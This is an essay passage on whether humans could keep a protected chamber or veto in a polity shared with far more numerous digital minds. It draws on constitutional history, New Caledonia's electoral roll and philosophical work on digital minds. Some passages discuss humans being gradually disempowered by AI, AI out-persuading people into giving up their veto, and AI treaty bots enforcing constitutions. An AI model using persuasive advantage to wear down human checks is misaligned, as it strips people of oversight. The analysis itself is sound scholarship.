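Republicans had good reasons to exclude these claimants. Black men could not vote in the elections that produced them, and one of Georgia's choices for the Senate was Alexander Stephens, who had been vice president of the Confederacy. The Constitution also lets each house judge the elections of its own members. But the legal argument was open to doubt, and the exclusion succeeded mainly because the Union had won the war. In a shared chamber where humans held half the seats, the digital members could do the same if one human joined them in rejecting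 the other humans' credentials. A separate human chamber that judged its own elections would avoid this, as long as officials kept treating its decisions as law.

### Chambers that survived

Voters have sometimes protected an upper chamber after its own members agreed to weaken it. Matteo Renzi's government in Italy wanted to replace a Senate of 315 elected members with one of 100, mostly regional councillors and mayors, and to end its power to bring down governments. The Senate passed the plan by 180 votes to 112. Support in parliament was below two thirds, so opponents could demand a referendum. In December 2016, 59 per cent of voters rejected the plan.

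Ireland's upper house, the Seanad, also passed a bill for its own abolition. Voters rejected it in October 2013 by 51.7 per cent to 48.3. The Seanad can only delay ordinary bills, and few people defended its record, but many voters seem to have distrusted a government that wanted fewer checks on itself. Renzi had promised to resign if he lost, so part of the Italian vote was a judgment on him. Neither chamber owed its survival to a protected unit defending it. In 2020 Italians voted by a large majority to cut the Senate to 200 members, without changing its powers.

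Canada's Senate is unelected and often unpopular, but the Supreme Court of Canada advised in 2014 that abolishing it would require the consent of all ten provinces. This is probably the most secure of the three protections, because it does not depend on national public opinion.

A referendum on the Italian or Irish model would do little to protect humans if digital minds voted in it too, so humans would need a separate vote.

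### Land, oil and dependence on people

The rules protecting an upper chamber may matter less than who holds power outside parliament. The House of Lords seems to be an example. Agriculture produced about a fifth of Britain's national income in the early 1850s and less than a tenth by 1900. Cheap grain from North America drove down farm rents from the 1870s, and most male farm workers gained the vote in 1884. The Lords kept their full veto during this decline, but lost it within two years of using it against taxes on land. On this reading, a chamber can keep its formal powers after the social power behind it has declined, as long as it does not resist anything important.

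Wyoming is a counter-example. Its economy is well under 1 per cent of the American total, yet its senators regularly help to defeat bills backed by senators who represent most Americans. The House of Lords had neither a fixed membership nor an entrenched veto. But entrenchment works only because judges, officials and soldiers in the larger states obey the Constitution, which they have reason to do because their own rights and offices depend on it. Entrenchment would protect humans in the same way only if digital minds had comparable reasons to obey.

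*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that humans could lose influence without any sudden seizure of power, as AI takes over the work that states now need people to do. It compares such a state with a rentier state, which lives on income from oil or other resources instead of taxing its people and so has less need to please them. Elections might continue but matter less and less. Officials would risk less by ignoring voters or withdrawing civil liberties, and oversight boards would have to rely on AI to understand what other AI systems were doing. A human chamber could likewise lose influence while keeping all its legal powers, voting on bills that its members could not assess.

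*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, repeats the comparison and adds that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have used oil money to provide jobs and subsidies for citizens while allowing them little say in politics. Their example suggests that humans might become comfortable but powerless. This seems avoidable, since Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. The paper advises passing the tax before governments lose the incentive to do so, and the same reasoning favours entrenching a human veto early.

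However, Norway's government still needs Norwegians as workers, soldiers and officials, whereas a state run by digital minds might not need humans for anything. How soon that could happen is uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while humans still did essential work, they would keep some of the bargaining power that landowners lost.

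### Persuading humans to give up a veto

A rule that requires human consent does not protect humans if AI systems can talk them into giving it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well current systems persuade, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the political experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again.

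Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to charity.

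These were single conversations, with a median length of about 14 minutes, about questions in which participants had little at stake. People would probably be harder to persuade to give up their last veto, especially if opponents warned them what that meant. Humans could also have their own AI advisers. Even so, the Irish referendum would have gone the other way if fewer than 2 per cent of voters had switched sides, and a digital majority could repeat its campaign indefinitely.

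The experiments also suggest a partial defence, which is to limit the length and speed of AI replies. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A constitution could impose similar limits on campaigns before any vote on human rights or powers, and could require the measure to pass twice, several years apart. The limits would be hard to enforce in private conversations.

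### Constitutions enforced by AI

If written guarantees fail because later majorities reinterpret or ignore them, humans might want an enforcer that cannot change its mind. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI "treaty bots", exact copies of minds committed to the task, could enforce treaties and constitutions permanently. They want such stability because revolutions and expropriations might come at the pace of digital life, so often that a person would be unlikely to survive all those that occurred in an ordinary lifespan.

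The two sides would first have to trust the enforcer. Bostrom and Shulman describe two ways of building one. The parties could construct it together so that both understand it, but this fails if one plants a flaw that the other cannot detect. Or the less capable party could design it and the more capable one could inspect it, but this fails if the less capable party cannot build anything good enough. Humans dealing with far more capable digital minds might face both problems. They would do better to build and test an enforcer early, while they could still check it, although early systems would also be the least reliable.

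Even a trustworthy enforcer would have to interpret its instructions. A treaty bot told to protect each state's equal vote in the Senate might allow an amendment that stripped the Senate of its powers, because the votes would still be equal. If its makers told it to protect the rule's purpose, it would have to decide what that purpose was. It would then both interpret the rule, as a constitutional court does, and enforce its own interpretation, which nobody could change by appointing new judges.

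Permanence is also dangerous because it could block reforms such as the Fourteenth Amendment. An enforcer of Article V in 1866 might have insisted on seating the southern senators, who could then have stopped the amendment. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that the same technology could enforce tyranny as well as minority rights, and that better coordination tools could make despots harder to overthrow. They advise against making many specific permanent choices early, particularly ones that might remove the will to reverse them. They also want several groups in society to share control of any autonomous security force.

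A more limited enforcer could protect the procedure for changing the constitution and leave its contents open. It might only keep the human chamber's powers in force until humans and digital minds both voted to change them. The two sides could then correct mistakes by agreement, but digital minds wronged by the human veto would need the consent of the people who benefited from it to change it.

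## Territories people can move between and kinds they cannot leave

The extra weight of a small state or canton belongs to the place, so everyone who lives there shares it. A Californian who moves to Wyoming has about 67 times as much weight in the Senate as before, and loses it by moving back. A human chamber would give extra weight to a kind of being, so a digital mind could not acquire it by moving. If that difference matters morally, equal representation of states is a poor precedent for a human chamber, even if giving Wyoming two senators is fair.

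### The right to move

The argument for treating places differently is that a person's weight in the Senate depends only on their address, which anyone may change, so living in California reduces the weight of a person's vote without making that person permanently worth less. A state also cannot keep newcomers off the electoral roll for long. In 1972 the Supreme Court struck down Tennessee's one-year residency requirement for voting and suggested that thirty days was ample. Moreover, people in different states share most of the interests they care about. A Californian farmer, for example, often gains when Wyoming's senators vote for farm subsidies.

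The same is partly true in Europe. A German who moves to Malta can vote there for the European Parliament and so gets about nine times as much representation. But until she becomes a Maltese citizen, she can't help choose the government that casts Malta's vote in the Council.

The Census Bureau estimates from surveys that about 8 million Americans, or 2.5 per cent, moved to a different state in 2022. Only about two fifths of Wyoming's residents were born there. Moving between countries is rarer in the EU, where about 14 million citizens, or about 3 per cent, live in a member country other than their own.

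Hardly any people who move between states do so to gain more representation in the Senate. If many did, they would leave large states for small ones and the population gap between those states would close, but it has widened since 1790. The Free State Project, a campaign to gather libertarians in New Hampshire, where they would have more influence, has persuaded only several thousand people to move in two decades.

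Nearly three fifths of Americans live in the state where they were born. In 1748 David Hume attacked the idea that people consent to a government by staying under it. He wrote that a poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no real choice about leaving. A nurse in Fresno who looks after her father likewise has the legal right to live in Cheyenne but little real choice about moving there.

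Being able to change groups doesn't make a rule fair. A parliament that gave Protestants half the seats would wrong Catholics even though they can convert, because nobody should have to give up a faith to get an equal vote. Moving to Wyoming is usually a smaller sacrifice than converting, but it is still a sacrifice. In *Reynolds v. Sims*, the Supreme Court made no allowance for Birmingham residents' ability to move to rural Alabama.

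A weaker form of the argument survives. Open borders can't justify unequal votes, but they keep the inequality from becoming a caste system. Most of Wyoming's residents came from somewhere else, and many of their children will leave. This holds only where the borders are open to everyone. Swiss Jews gained the right to settle in any canton only in 1866. Oregon joined the Union in 1859 with a constitution that barred Black people from moving there, so its two senators were a privilege they were denied because of their race.

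### New Caledonia's frozen roll

French citizens can move freely to New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific with about 268,000 people, but most newcomers can never join its electorate. Colonisation had made the indigenous Kanak a minority there. In 1972 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, recommended mass immigration by French citizens to head off Kanak nationalism. Kanak leaders therefore had good reason to fear that Paris could outvote them by bringing in more French citizens.

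After years of violence in New Caledonia in the 1980s, supporters and opponents of independence agreed on a path towards self-determination. They signed the Nouméa Accord with the French government in 1998, and 72 per cent of voters approved it, according to *Marie-Hélène Gillot et al v France*, a complaint that 21 excluded residents brought to the UN Human Rights Committee. The accord limited voting for the Congress and three provincial assemblies to people with an established connection to the territory.

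It was unclear at first whether people who moved to New Caledonia later could ever qualify to vote. *Rapport sur la proposition de loi organique portant intégration des natifs* (Canayer, 2026), a French Senate report, explains that the 1999 law admitted people who had lived there for ten years and were on a list of residents not yet entitled to vote. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, took this to mean a list that officials updated every year, so someone who arrived in 2000 could have voted from 2010. Supporters of a strict limit objected that the signatories of the Nouméa Accord had not meant this. In 2007 parliament amended the constitution to fix the list as it stood in 1998, which meant that someone who arrived in 2000 could not qualify however long they stayed.

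The number of people shut out inevitably grew, from 7.5 per cent of the general electoral roll in 1999 to 19.3 per cent in 2023, according to French government figures in Canayer's report. They could still vote for the French president, the National Assembly and their town councils.

The leading legal challenge, *Py v. France* (2005), began before the freeze. Bruno Py, a law lecturer, moved to Nouméa in 1995 and could not vote in the 1999 provincial elections because he had not lived there for ten years. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the rule had a legitimate aim, to stop recent arrivals with weak ties from deciding the territory's future. But the judges said that the requirement "might appear disproportionate" because the territory's Congress could create offences punishable by prison and ten years was as long as two of its terms.

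The judges still upheld the residence rule. Article 56 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows for "local requirements" in overseas territories. Critics call it the colonial clause, as Kappé notes in a commentary on the dispute. The judges found such requirements in New Caledonia's history. The residence rule had helped to calm a bloody conflict, and the whole system was "incomplete and provisional", a stage on the way to self-determination. They also cited the Human Rights Committee, which had ruled against the 21 residents in 2002. The committee thought the limits distinguished people by their ties to the territory, not by ethnic origin, and were reasonable only for votes within a process of self-determination.

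This supports the present roll less than it appears to. The judges in *Py* considered a ten-year wait, not a permanent bar, and they relied on a transition that has now lasted more than 25 years. Voters rejected independence in three referendums between 2018 and 2021, though most supporters of independence boycotted the last one, and there is no agreement on what comes next. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that campaigners who had just lost a challenge in France to the frozen roll planned to take it to the European court.

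In 2024 the French government tried to replace the freeze with a moving limit. Its bill would have given the vote to everyone born in New Caledonia and to any French citizen who had lived there for ten consecutive years. Riots broke out in May as the National Assembly passed the bill, which the government later dropped. The unrest caused 14 deaths and about €2 billion in damage, and the economy shrank by an estimated 13.5 per cent, according to RNZ's *France commits more financial help to New Caledonia* (2026).

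A broader settlement negotiated at Bougival, near Paris, failed too. The main independence coalition, the FLNKS, rejected it, and in April 2026 the National Assembly voted 190 to 107 to reject the bill without debate, as Devpolicy Blog's *After Bougival* (2026) reports. Parliament then made a smaller change before the provincial elections on 28 June, adding 10,575 people born in New Caledonia to the special roll. Canayer notes that 4,145 of them had Kanak customary status, so the roll had left out some of the people it was supposed to protect, although Devpolicy Blog adds that some may have chosen not to register. Decloitre's *French Constitutional Council approves changes to New Caledonia’s electoral roll* (2026) reports that the Council approved the change because birth in the territory was a sign of lasting ties to it. About 1,700 spouses and civil partners of voters stayed off the roll.

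Neither side was satisfied. Emmanuel Tjibaou, a pro-independence member of the National Assembly, said that nobody could alter the roll without the agreement of the colonised people. Sonia Backès, a pro-French leader, called the limited opening "democratically unacceptable" (Decloitre, 2026, *New Caledonia provincial elections set for June but voter roll changes*). About 26,000 people, or 12 per cent of the general roll, still can't vote for the territory's own institutions. According to Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Avenir institutionnel* (2026), the overseas minister said in late November that talks on the territory's future would not resume before the French president's term ends in 2027, though she proposed further changes to the law in the meantime.

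Congress also gives some places extra weight. The South has 32 of the 54 seats, the North 15 and the Loyalty Islands 7. Based on the final roll in Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Provinciales* (2026), the South has one seat for about 3,980 voters and the North has one for about 2,870, so a northern vote weighs 1.4 times as much as a southern one. Pro-French parties want more seats for the South, but the weighting has caused far less conflict than the roll. A southerner already on the roll can move north, whereas a teacher who arrived in 1999 can do nothing to qualify for the roll.

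The strongest reason for New Caledonia's frozen electoral roll also applies to humans, since companies or governments might create digital minds to win votes. But the people France admitted to the roll in 2026 had grown up under the territory's laws and had no other home, and even many defenders of the roll found their exclusion hard to justify. Most digital minds would be in the same position as these people, rather than that of someone who had moved there from mainland France.

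### Chambers for peoples and races

Bosnia and Herzegovina gives equal seats to kinds of people. Under the constitution that came with the 1995 peace, its House of Peoples has five Bosniaks, five Croats and five Serbs, and citizens who belong to none of these groups cannot sit in it. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged the rule at the European Court of Human Rights and won in 2009. The judges accepted that it had helped to end a brutal war, but thought that peace no longer required such a complete exclusion. Fifteen years later, Bosnia still had not changed the rule. Bosnians declare their own ethnicity, so Sejdić could in principle have become eligible by calling himself a Croat, but like the Catholic, he should not have to deny who he is in order to stand.

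South Africa's constitution of 1983 divided parliament by race. White voters elected 178 members, voters whom the state classified as Coloured elected 85 and Indian voters elected 45, a ratio of roughly 4:2:1. Black Africans, more than two thirds of the population, had no chamber. The ratio broadly followed the sizes of the three groups it included, but because the constitution fixed it, white members would have kept their majority even if the other two groups had outgrown the white population. In some years a government board moved hundreds of people from one racial category to another, so a person's political rights depended on an official's opinion of their ancestry. A human chamber would not repeat the worst feature of this system, because digital minds would have a chamber of their own. But humans would probably write the rules while they still held nearly all the power, much as white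 voters approved the 1983 constitution by two to one in a referendum open only to them.

### Uploads as migrants

The line between humans and digital minds might be easier to cross than the one between species. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and that a person could survive as an emulation much as people survive a coma. Uploading would then be a kind of migration. But if they are wrong, it would kill the person and create a different one with the same memories, and nobody should have to take that risk to change constituency.

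Suppose that a woman with a fatal illness survives by uploading. Two rules in American law could govern her vote. People who move to another state vote in the new one, while people who move abroad may keep voting for Congress in the state where they last lived, even if they never return. Under the first rule, she would vote in the digital chamber. If the two chambers had equal seats and powers, staying alive would reduce her voting weight in the running example to a thousandth of what it was, a far larger drop than a move from Wyoming to California would cause.

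Under the second rule she would keep her human vote. This seems kinder, and it would be harmless while uploads were rare. But if five billion of the 8 billion humans eventually uploaded, they would hold most of the votes in the human chamber, even though no newcomer had joined it. They might see little reason to pay for clean air, even if they remembered their bodies fondly. Their copies would also remember having had a vote, so the rule would have to make all the copies of one person share one vote.

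An emulation that never had a body is a harder case. Engineers might combine scans of several people into a new adult mind that resembles the uploaded woman as closely as one person resembles another. If she keeps her vote because she has a human mind, the new emulation should have a vote too. If she keeps it because she was on the roll before she uploaded, the new emulation doesn't qualify, and the human chamber has a frozen roll. One defense of that rule is that she would lose a vote she already had, while the new emulation would not. Young people born in New Caledonia to parents who arrived after 1998 had no vote to lose either, and France decided that this was not a good enough reason to exclude them.

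The polity could instead let digital minds cross in the other direction, perhaps by living for ten years in a biological body. If they crossed as often as Americans change states, 200 billion of them would apply in the first year, 25 times the number of humans. If a quota limited admissions each year to 1 per cent of the chamber's electorate, and the human population stayed stable, the original humans and their descendants would keep a majority for about 70 years. But the first year's quota would admit only 80 million of the 8 trillion digital minds, or one in 100,000, which is too few to count as freedom to move.

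If 2.5 per cent of Californians moved to Wyoming in one year, they would outnumber the people already living there, and Wyoming would still have its two senators. The newcomers wouldn't defeat the purpose of those seats, which is to protect whoever lives in the state. Seats reserved for humans would protect particular beings and would fail if others came to fill them, so a human chamber could not have the openness that makes the weight given to territories tolerable.

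Representation by territory would not keep humans from being outvoted. A digital mind could move between data centres in seconds, so it would have a strong reason to register wherever its vote counted most. If 8 trillion digital minds spread evenly across the fifty American states, each state would have 160 billion, enough to outvote Wyoming's 590,000 humans by about 270,000 to one.

### What the two principles allow

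Bostrom and Shulman's principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination forbids ranking otherwise identical minds by what they run on. A chamber would violate it by excluding the uploaded woman on the ground that silicon minds matter less. Their principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination forbids ranking such minds by how they came to exist, so a chamber that admitted her would still violate it by excluding the bodiless emulation on the ground that manufactured minds matter less.

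Bostrom and Shulman mention possible exceptions, but these do little to help humans. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren thought that relationships can raise a being's moral status, as with babies and pets. Shelly Kagan thinks that a severely disabled human may have a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, because the human could easily have had ordinary human abilities. Both views would raise the standing of beings with limited capacities, but neither gives a reason to rank an emulation with an ordinary adult mind below an ordinary adult human.

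The principles do not require identical treatment, however. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a doctor may give a scarce treatment to the younger of two patients, who will gain more from it, without thinking the older one matters less. Parents may put their own children first, and people may owe more to those they have made promises to. A closed human chamber is therefore permissible only if a reason of this kind justifies it.

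Favouring one's own community is the most natural reason to reserve a share of power for humans, but it is a weak one. Shulman and Bostrom note that digital minds could belong to human communities as advisers, administrators or assistants, and that people might have closer ties to them than to distant human strangers. A rule based on social ties would admit many digital minds and might leave out some humans.

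A mind's ability to copy itself is a better ground for limiting its vote than what it is made of. But the limit would have to exempt minds that verifiably gave up copying. If all 8 trillion did so, they could join the human chamber, and biological humans would again be a tenth of one per cent of its voters.

The remaining possible basis for a fixed human share is a difference in interests. Biological humans need breathable air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and emulations do not. American law has allowed votes to be allocated by interest on a small scale. In *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973), the Supreme Court let a Californian water district give votes only to landowners, in proportion to the value of their land, because the district did little except store and distribute water and its charges fell on the land. The case also shows the danger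 of this approach, because residents who owned no land had no vote on how the district handled a flood that threatened their homes in 1969.

This reasoning supports giving those who depend on the atmosphere and the food supply to stay alive a veto over such matters. It does not support a veto over every law, since digital minds would have as much at stake as humans in most of them. Individuals could also move into and out of the group that holds the veto. A digital mind that moved permanently into a biological body would gain a vote on air quality, and the uploaded woman would lose hers for the same reason that a farmer who sells his land loses his vote in the water district.

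## Could humans and digital minds be parties to a compact?

A difference in interests might justify a human veto over air quality or the food supply, but an agreement could justify more. If humans and digital minds had each joined a common polity on stated terms that included a human chamber, the digital majority would owe humans that chamber even after it stopped needing them. Compact theorists defend Delaware's equal vote on these grounds. The argument works here only if humans and digital minds were two self-governing parties beforehand and each accepted terms it could have refused.

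### Who could be a party

A party to an agreement has to understand the terms, keep them when they become inconvenient, and have aims of its own. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) defend an account of personhood with nearly the same requirements. They follow the American philosopher John Rawls, who held that a person, in politics, is anyone with two "moral powers". The first is a sense of justice, which is the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The second is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, which is a view of what makes life worthwhile. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, so a system without feelings could be a person and have a claim to full political rights.

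By the same standard, a digital mind that could suffer but could not grasp an agreement would deserve protection, as an infant does, but could not be a party to one. The moral powers also take time to exercise. A system running for only a few minutes could hardly keep a promise, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that it could be a person, though they note that it might be sentient.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think that today's systems have the moral powers, and they expect future systems to acquire them only if somebody deliberately builds them in. Humans could therefore avoid the question by never creating a second party. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which a range of political and civil organisations endorsed in 2026, opposes both legal personhood for AI and the design of systems that would deserve it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar agree that people can choose whether to create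 artificial persons, but argue that people must respect any that exist.

### Prior self-government

Humans have governed themselves through separate states, but never as a single unit. Digital minds would probably begin as the property of companies, inside existing states and under laws made by others.

A mind created inside a state resembles a child born there more than a territory applying to join. Children born to Danish citizens don't negotiate the terms of their membership. They belong to the society whose laws they live under, and each gets one vote as an adult. If digital minds belong in the same way, there is no second party to a compact, and the national theorist's rule of equal votes applies to everyone, even though only humans had any independence to give up.

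Past extensions of the vote support the same conclusion. Only men elected New Zealand's parliament until women gained the vote in 1893. Men had governed themselves before then, but nobody thinks this made them a founding unit with a right to half the seats. A defender of the human chamber can reply that women did not outnumber those men by a thousand to one. That difference shows how badly humans might need protection, but it does not show that they made a compact with digital minds.

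It would also be unfair to hold a lack of self-government against digital minds if humans had imposed it. In 1960 the United Nations General Assembly declared that a colony's lack of political preparation should never be a pretext for delaying its independence. Many colonies had never governed themselves as countries within their existing borders. If digital minds have a similar right to govern themselves, they could be a party to a compact even if they had never exercised that right. But an early settlement would still be insecure, because a colony that accepts terms while its coloniser still rules has good reason to reopen them at independence, and so would digital minds.

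### Minds designed to agree

The American states could refuse the Constitution, and Rhode Island did so for two years. Humans might create digital minds that would never refuse.

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be permissible to engineer new minds that reliably support certain rights and privileges for humans. They think such privileges could be a defensible compromise, and compare them to the support that societies give to the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. They are less sure about engineering minds to support these privileges. Parents and schools routinely teach children to respect existing institutions, but many people would object to instilling that respect by altering genes, because that bypasses the child's own mind.

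They suggest that digital minds may differ from children in two ways. First, there may be no obvious default for a programmer to leave alone, so someone must choose the mind's preferences, and might reasonably choose ones with good consequences. Second, a genetically engineered person might have deeper wishes that conflicted with the engineered one, whereas a digital mind could be more unified, or could have a concern for humans so light that it caused no inner conflict and did not interfere with its other activities.

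These are reasonable arguments that humans may create such minds, but they do not show that the minds' agreement would justify anything. The lack of default preferences makes this harder to show, because whoever chooses the minds' preferences also chooses whether they agree. Suppose designers could make 8 trillion minds that would accept a human chamber, or 8 trillion that would accept having no vote. Unanimous agreement in either case would show what the designers wanted, not whether the terms were fair. The designers would have more control than New Zealand's government had when it packed its upper house to abolish it, because the government had to find people who were already willing to vote that way.

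In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad describe a more disturbing process. They imagine an emulation named Emma who starts to believe that it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems. The company that made her deletes the belief and gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values. If the company then asked her to accept a human veto, her answer would be worthless, even if it were sincere.

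Bradley and Saad give several reasons why the company could not justify its treatment of Emma by getting her consent:

- She cannot consent in advance to the process that produces her consent.
- She is not properly informed, because the company has to deceive her in order to test her.
- Her mind changes so much during training that agreement at one stage is no guarantee of agreement later.
- Consent needs stronger proof when an arrangement would ordinarily harm the person and mainly benefits others, as when someone gives a kidney to a stranger.

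Some of these problems would be less serious for a compact than for training. Humans do not consent to their upbringing, but as adults they can make binding contracts. Humans could tell digital minds the truth before asking them to agree, and ask again every few years. Humans would still have to show that they had not designed the minds to accept the compact. It would be legitimate to design a mind that keeps fair agreements, since any party needs that ability, but designing it to accept a particular agreement would replace its judgment with the designer's.

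An institution with nothing to gain from the terms could train some of the minds, give them time to reflect and revise their values, and guarantee that nobody would delete or retrain those who refused. If most still accepted a human chamber, that would be real evidence in its favour. But people worried about safety would have good reason to object, because a mind free to change its values might adopt dangerous ones. Alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that suit humans, therefore restricts some of the freedom that would make consent meaningful.

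Some critics would object even if digital minds sincerely agreed. The forum post *Digital Minds* suggests that creating sophisticated conscious beings merely to serve humans might be a kind of moral tragedy "even if they consent enthusiastically". This objection applies less strongly to a human chamber, which would leave digital minds free to live their own lives.

### Minds created after the signing

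Even if the first digital minds agreed freely, most digital minds would come into existence later. Jefferson raised the general problem in September 1789, when he asked in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* whether one generation has a right to bind the next. He started from the principle, quoted in *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". He meant that people may use the earth while they live but have no power over it once they die.

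In a letter, Jefferson estimated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in just under nineteen years. He concluded that every law and constitution should expire after nineteen years unless the living renewed it. He thought the power to repeal them was not enough, because faction, bribery and other obstacles often stop a majority from getting its way. According to the description of a Coursera course on the letter, Madison thought the proposals wildly impractical, and most later commentators have agreed.

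The digital minds that signed a compact could become a minority of the digital population long before any of them died. If that population doubled every year, the signatories would make up only half of it after one year. If a constitution should last only while most of those living under it have accepted it, this one would then need renewing every year. If 8 billion digital minds signed and the population grew to the 8 trillion of the running example, only one in a thousand would have agreed to the terms.

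Copying makes it harder to say who has agreed. A copy made after the signing would remember accepting the terms, but Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. The original's promise would clearly bind the copy only if it is another instance. A mind restored from a backup made before the signing would not remember any promise, and whoever controlled the backups could create as many of these unbound minds as they could afford to run.

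Madison's reply to Jefferson offers humans a better argument. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes him as saying that the living have a title to the earth only in its natural state, and that they owe something in return for what earlier generations added to it. Later Americans could therefore owe money for the war that secured their independence. Digital minds would inherit computers, power stations and most of their knowledge from humans, so by the same reasoning they would owe humans something in return.

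Such a debt could justify giving humans a share of income, but it is a poor reason to give them a fixed share of power. Parents give their children life and an education, but no country lets them control how their adult children vote. Madison also thought that people who live under a constitution without objecting have tacitly accepted it, but digital minds' silence would not be evidence of acceptance if someone had designed them not to object.

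### The 99.99 per cent compromise

A compact also needs terms that both sides have reason to accept. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide the world's resources: everything to humans, everything to digital minds, or 99.99 per cent to digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans.

Shulman and Bostrom judge the compromise by two standards. A total utilitarian wants the greatest sum of well-being, and would prefer to give everything to digital minds if those minds could turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans. By this standard, the compromise is about 99.99 per cent as good as the ideal. From an ordinary human point of view, they suggest it might be at least 90 per cent as good as humans having everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich.

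The compromise is most attractive before anyone knows which side will prevail. If each side had an even chance of taking everything and would otherwise get nothing, each could expect 50 per cent of its ideal. By settling, humans would get 90 per cent of theirs and digital minds 99.99 per cent. Gambling would be better for humans only if their chance of winning were above 90 per cent, and for digital minds only if theirs were above 99.99 per cent. Any damage from the conflict would make gambling worse for both. Shulman and Bostrom add that a compromise guards against the possibility that one side's moral views are mistaken.

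The figure of 90 per cent is open to question. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that Shulman and Bostrom never fully explain it, and supposes that they are relying on the idea that extra wealth matters less to people who are already rich. The figure depends heavily on how much less. If the economy became a million times as large as today's (six tenfold increases), a human share of 0.01 per cent would be a hundred times today's economy (two tenfold increases). If each increase were worth as much to humans as the one before, that share would give them only a third of the possible gain. If each were worth a tenth as much as the one before, it would give them 99 per cent. The same post cites Bostrom's earlier suggestion that people might invent expensive new ways to achieve very high well-being, in which case 0.01 per cent might leave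 them much worse off than the 90 per cent figure implies.

A tiny share of votes would not satisfy humans, even if a tiny share of resources would. In the running example, 0.01 per cent of the votes would be a tenth of what humans would have if every vote counted equally. A person can use a small amount of wealth to buy a house or medicine without anyone else's approval, but a small bloc of votes usually affects the outcome only when the other votes are almost evenly split.

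Humans would therefore need much more than 0.01 per cent of political power, and a general veto could deprive digital minds of far more than 0.01 per cent of their resources. If a human chamber blocked a law that would have raised the world's output by 5 per cent, the lost output would be 500 times the entire human share.

The compromise over resources works because it gives humans something they value highly and digital minds can easily spare. A veto over any reduction in the human share of resources would follow the same principle. As long as courts limited the veto to such reductions, digital minds would directly lose no more than the share it protected. Giving humans control over every other law would need a separate argument.

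Humans might also claim resources based on need. The same forum post notes that disabled people in many countries receive benefits that others do not, and that few people consider this unfair. Humans could have a similar claim to a higher income if they needed more than digital minds to survive, but the comparison does not support a claim to extra votes, since disabled people do not get them.

### When to sign

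Humans have a strong reason to settle terms early, because they will probably have the most bargaining power while digital minds are few and depend on humans for hardware and electricity. Bostrom and Shulman think it is already time to consider what a shared society might look like. But an agreement made while humans have all the power would be the hardest to defend. Delaware could have refused the Constitution and kept its own government, whereas a digital mind whose owner would switch it off for refusing might accept almost anything. Under the Vienna Convention of 1969, a treaty is void if one state obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force, and digital minds could fairly object to such an agreement on similar grounds.

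Some theorists might answer that justice depends on what parties with different strengths would agree to. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such theories could entitle humans to a large share if humans were much more powerful than digital minds, but they warn that giving weight to bargaining power comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'". The argument would also be dangerous for humans to rely on, because digital minds could use it to demand new terms once they became stronger.

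Rawls thought that people have reason to accept fair terms when no one can dominate the rest, resources are limited but not desperately scarce, and everyone gains from cooperating. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that these conditions would hold between humans and artificial persons, who could copy themselves easily and survive indefinitely. Any period of roughly equal power might also be short. If power depended only on numbers and the digital population doubled every year, the two populations would be within a factor of two of each other for two years.

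An alternative is to look for terms that each side would accept without knowing whether it would be the stronger one. Rawls proposed something similar when he asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that humans could understand a digital mind's point of view well enough to do this. They think an AI trained on a vast record of human writing might understand humans better than humans understood it. Human negotiators could offer terms that seemed generous and still miss what mattered most to the other side. Early terms should therefore include a date for renegotiation, even though this would make them less permanent than humans wanted.

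### The charge of wrongful disenfranchisement

Waiting for a fairer moment would also do harm, because digital minds would have no say in the meantime. Bradley and Saad call this wrongful disenfranchisement and count it among ten wrongs done to Emma.

A company might respond by appointing a welfare officer to represent Emma. Bradley and Saad think this may be necessary but is far from enough. The officer could defend her inside the company but could not give her a voice in the wider legal and political system. The company also could not guarantee that customers would use her copies only in countries where they had adequate representation.

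Human trustees negotiating a compact for digital minds would be open to the same objection, particularly if humans appointed them. A possible remedy comes from contract law. In many common-law countries, a person who makes a contract as a minor can usually cancel it on reaching adulthood. A compact signed by trustees could bind humans at once but lapse unless digital minds later ratified it in a free vote. Humans would then have a reason to offer terms that digital minds would still accept once they were stronger.

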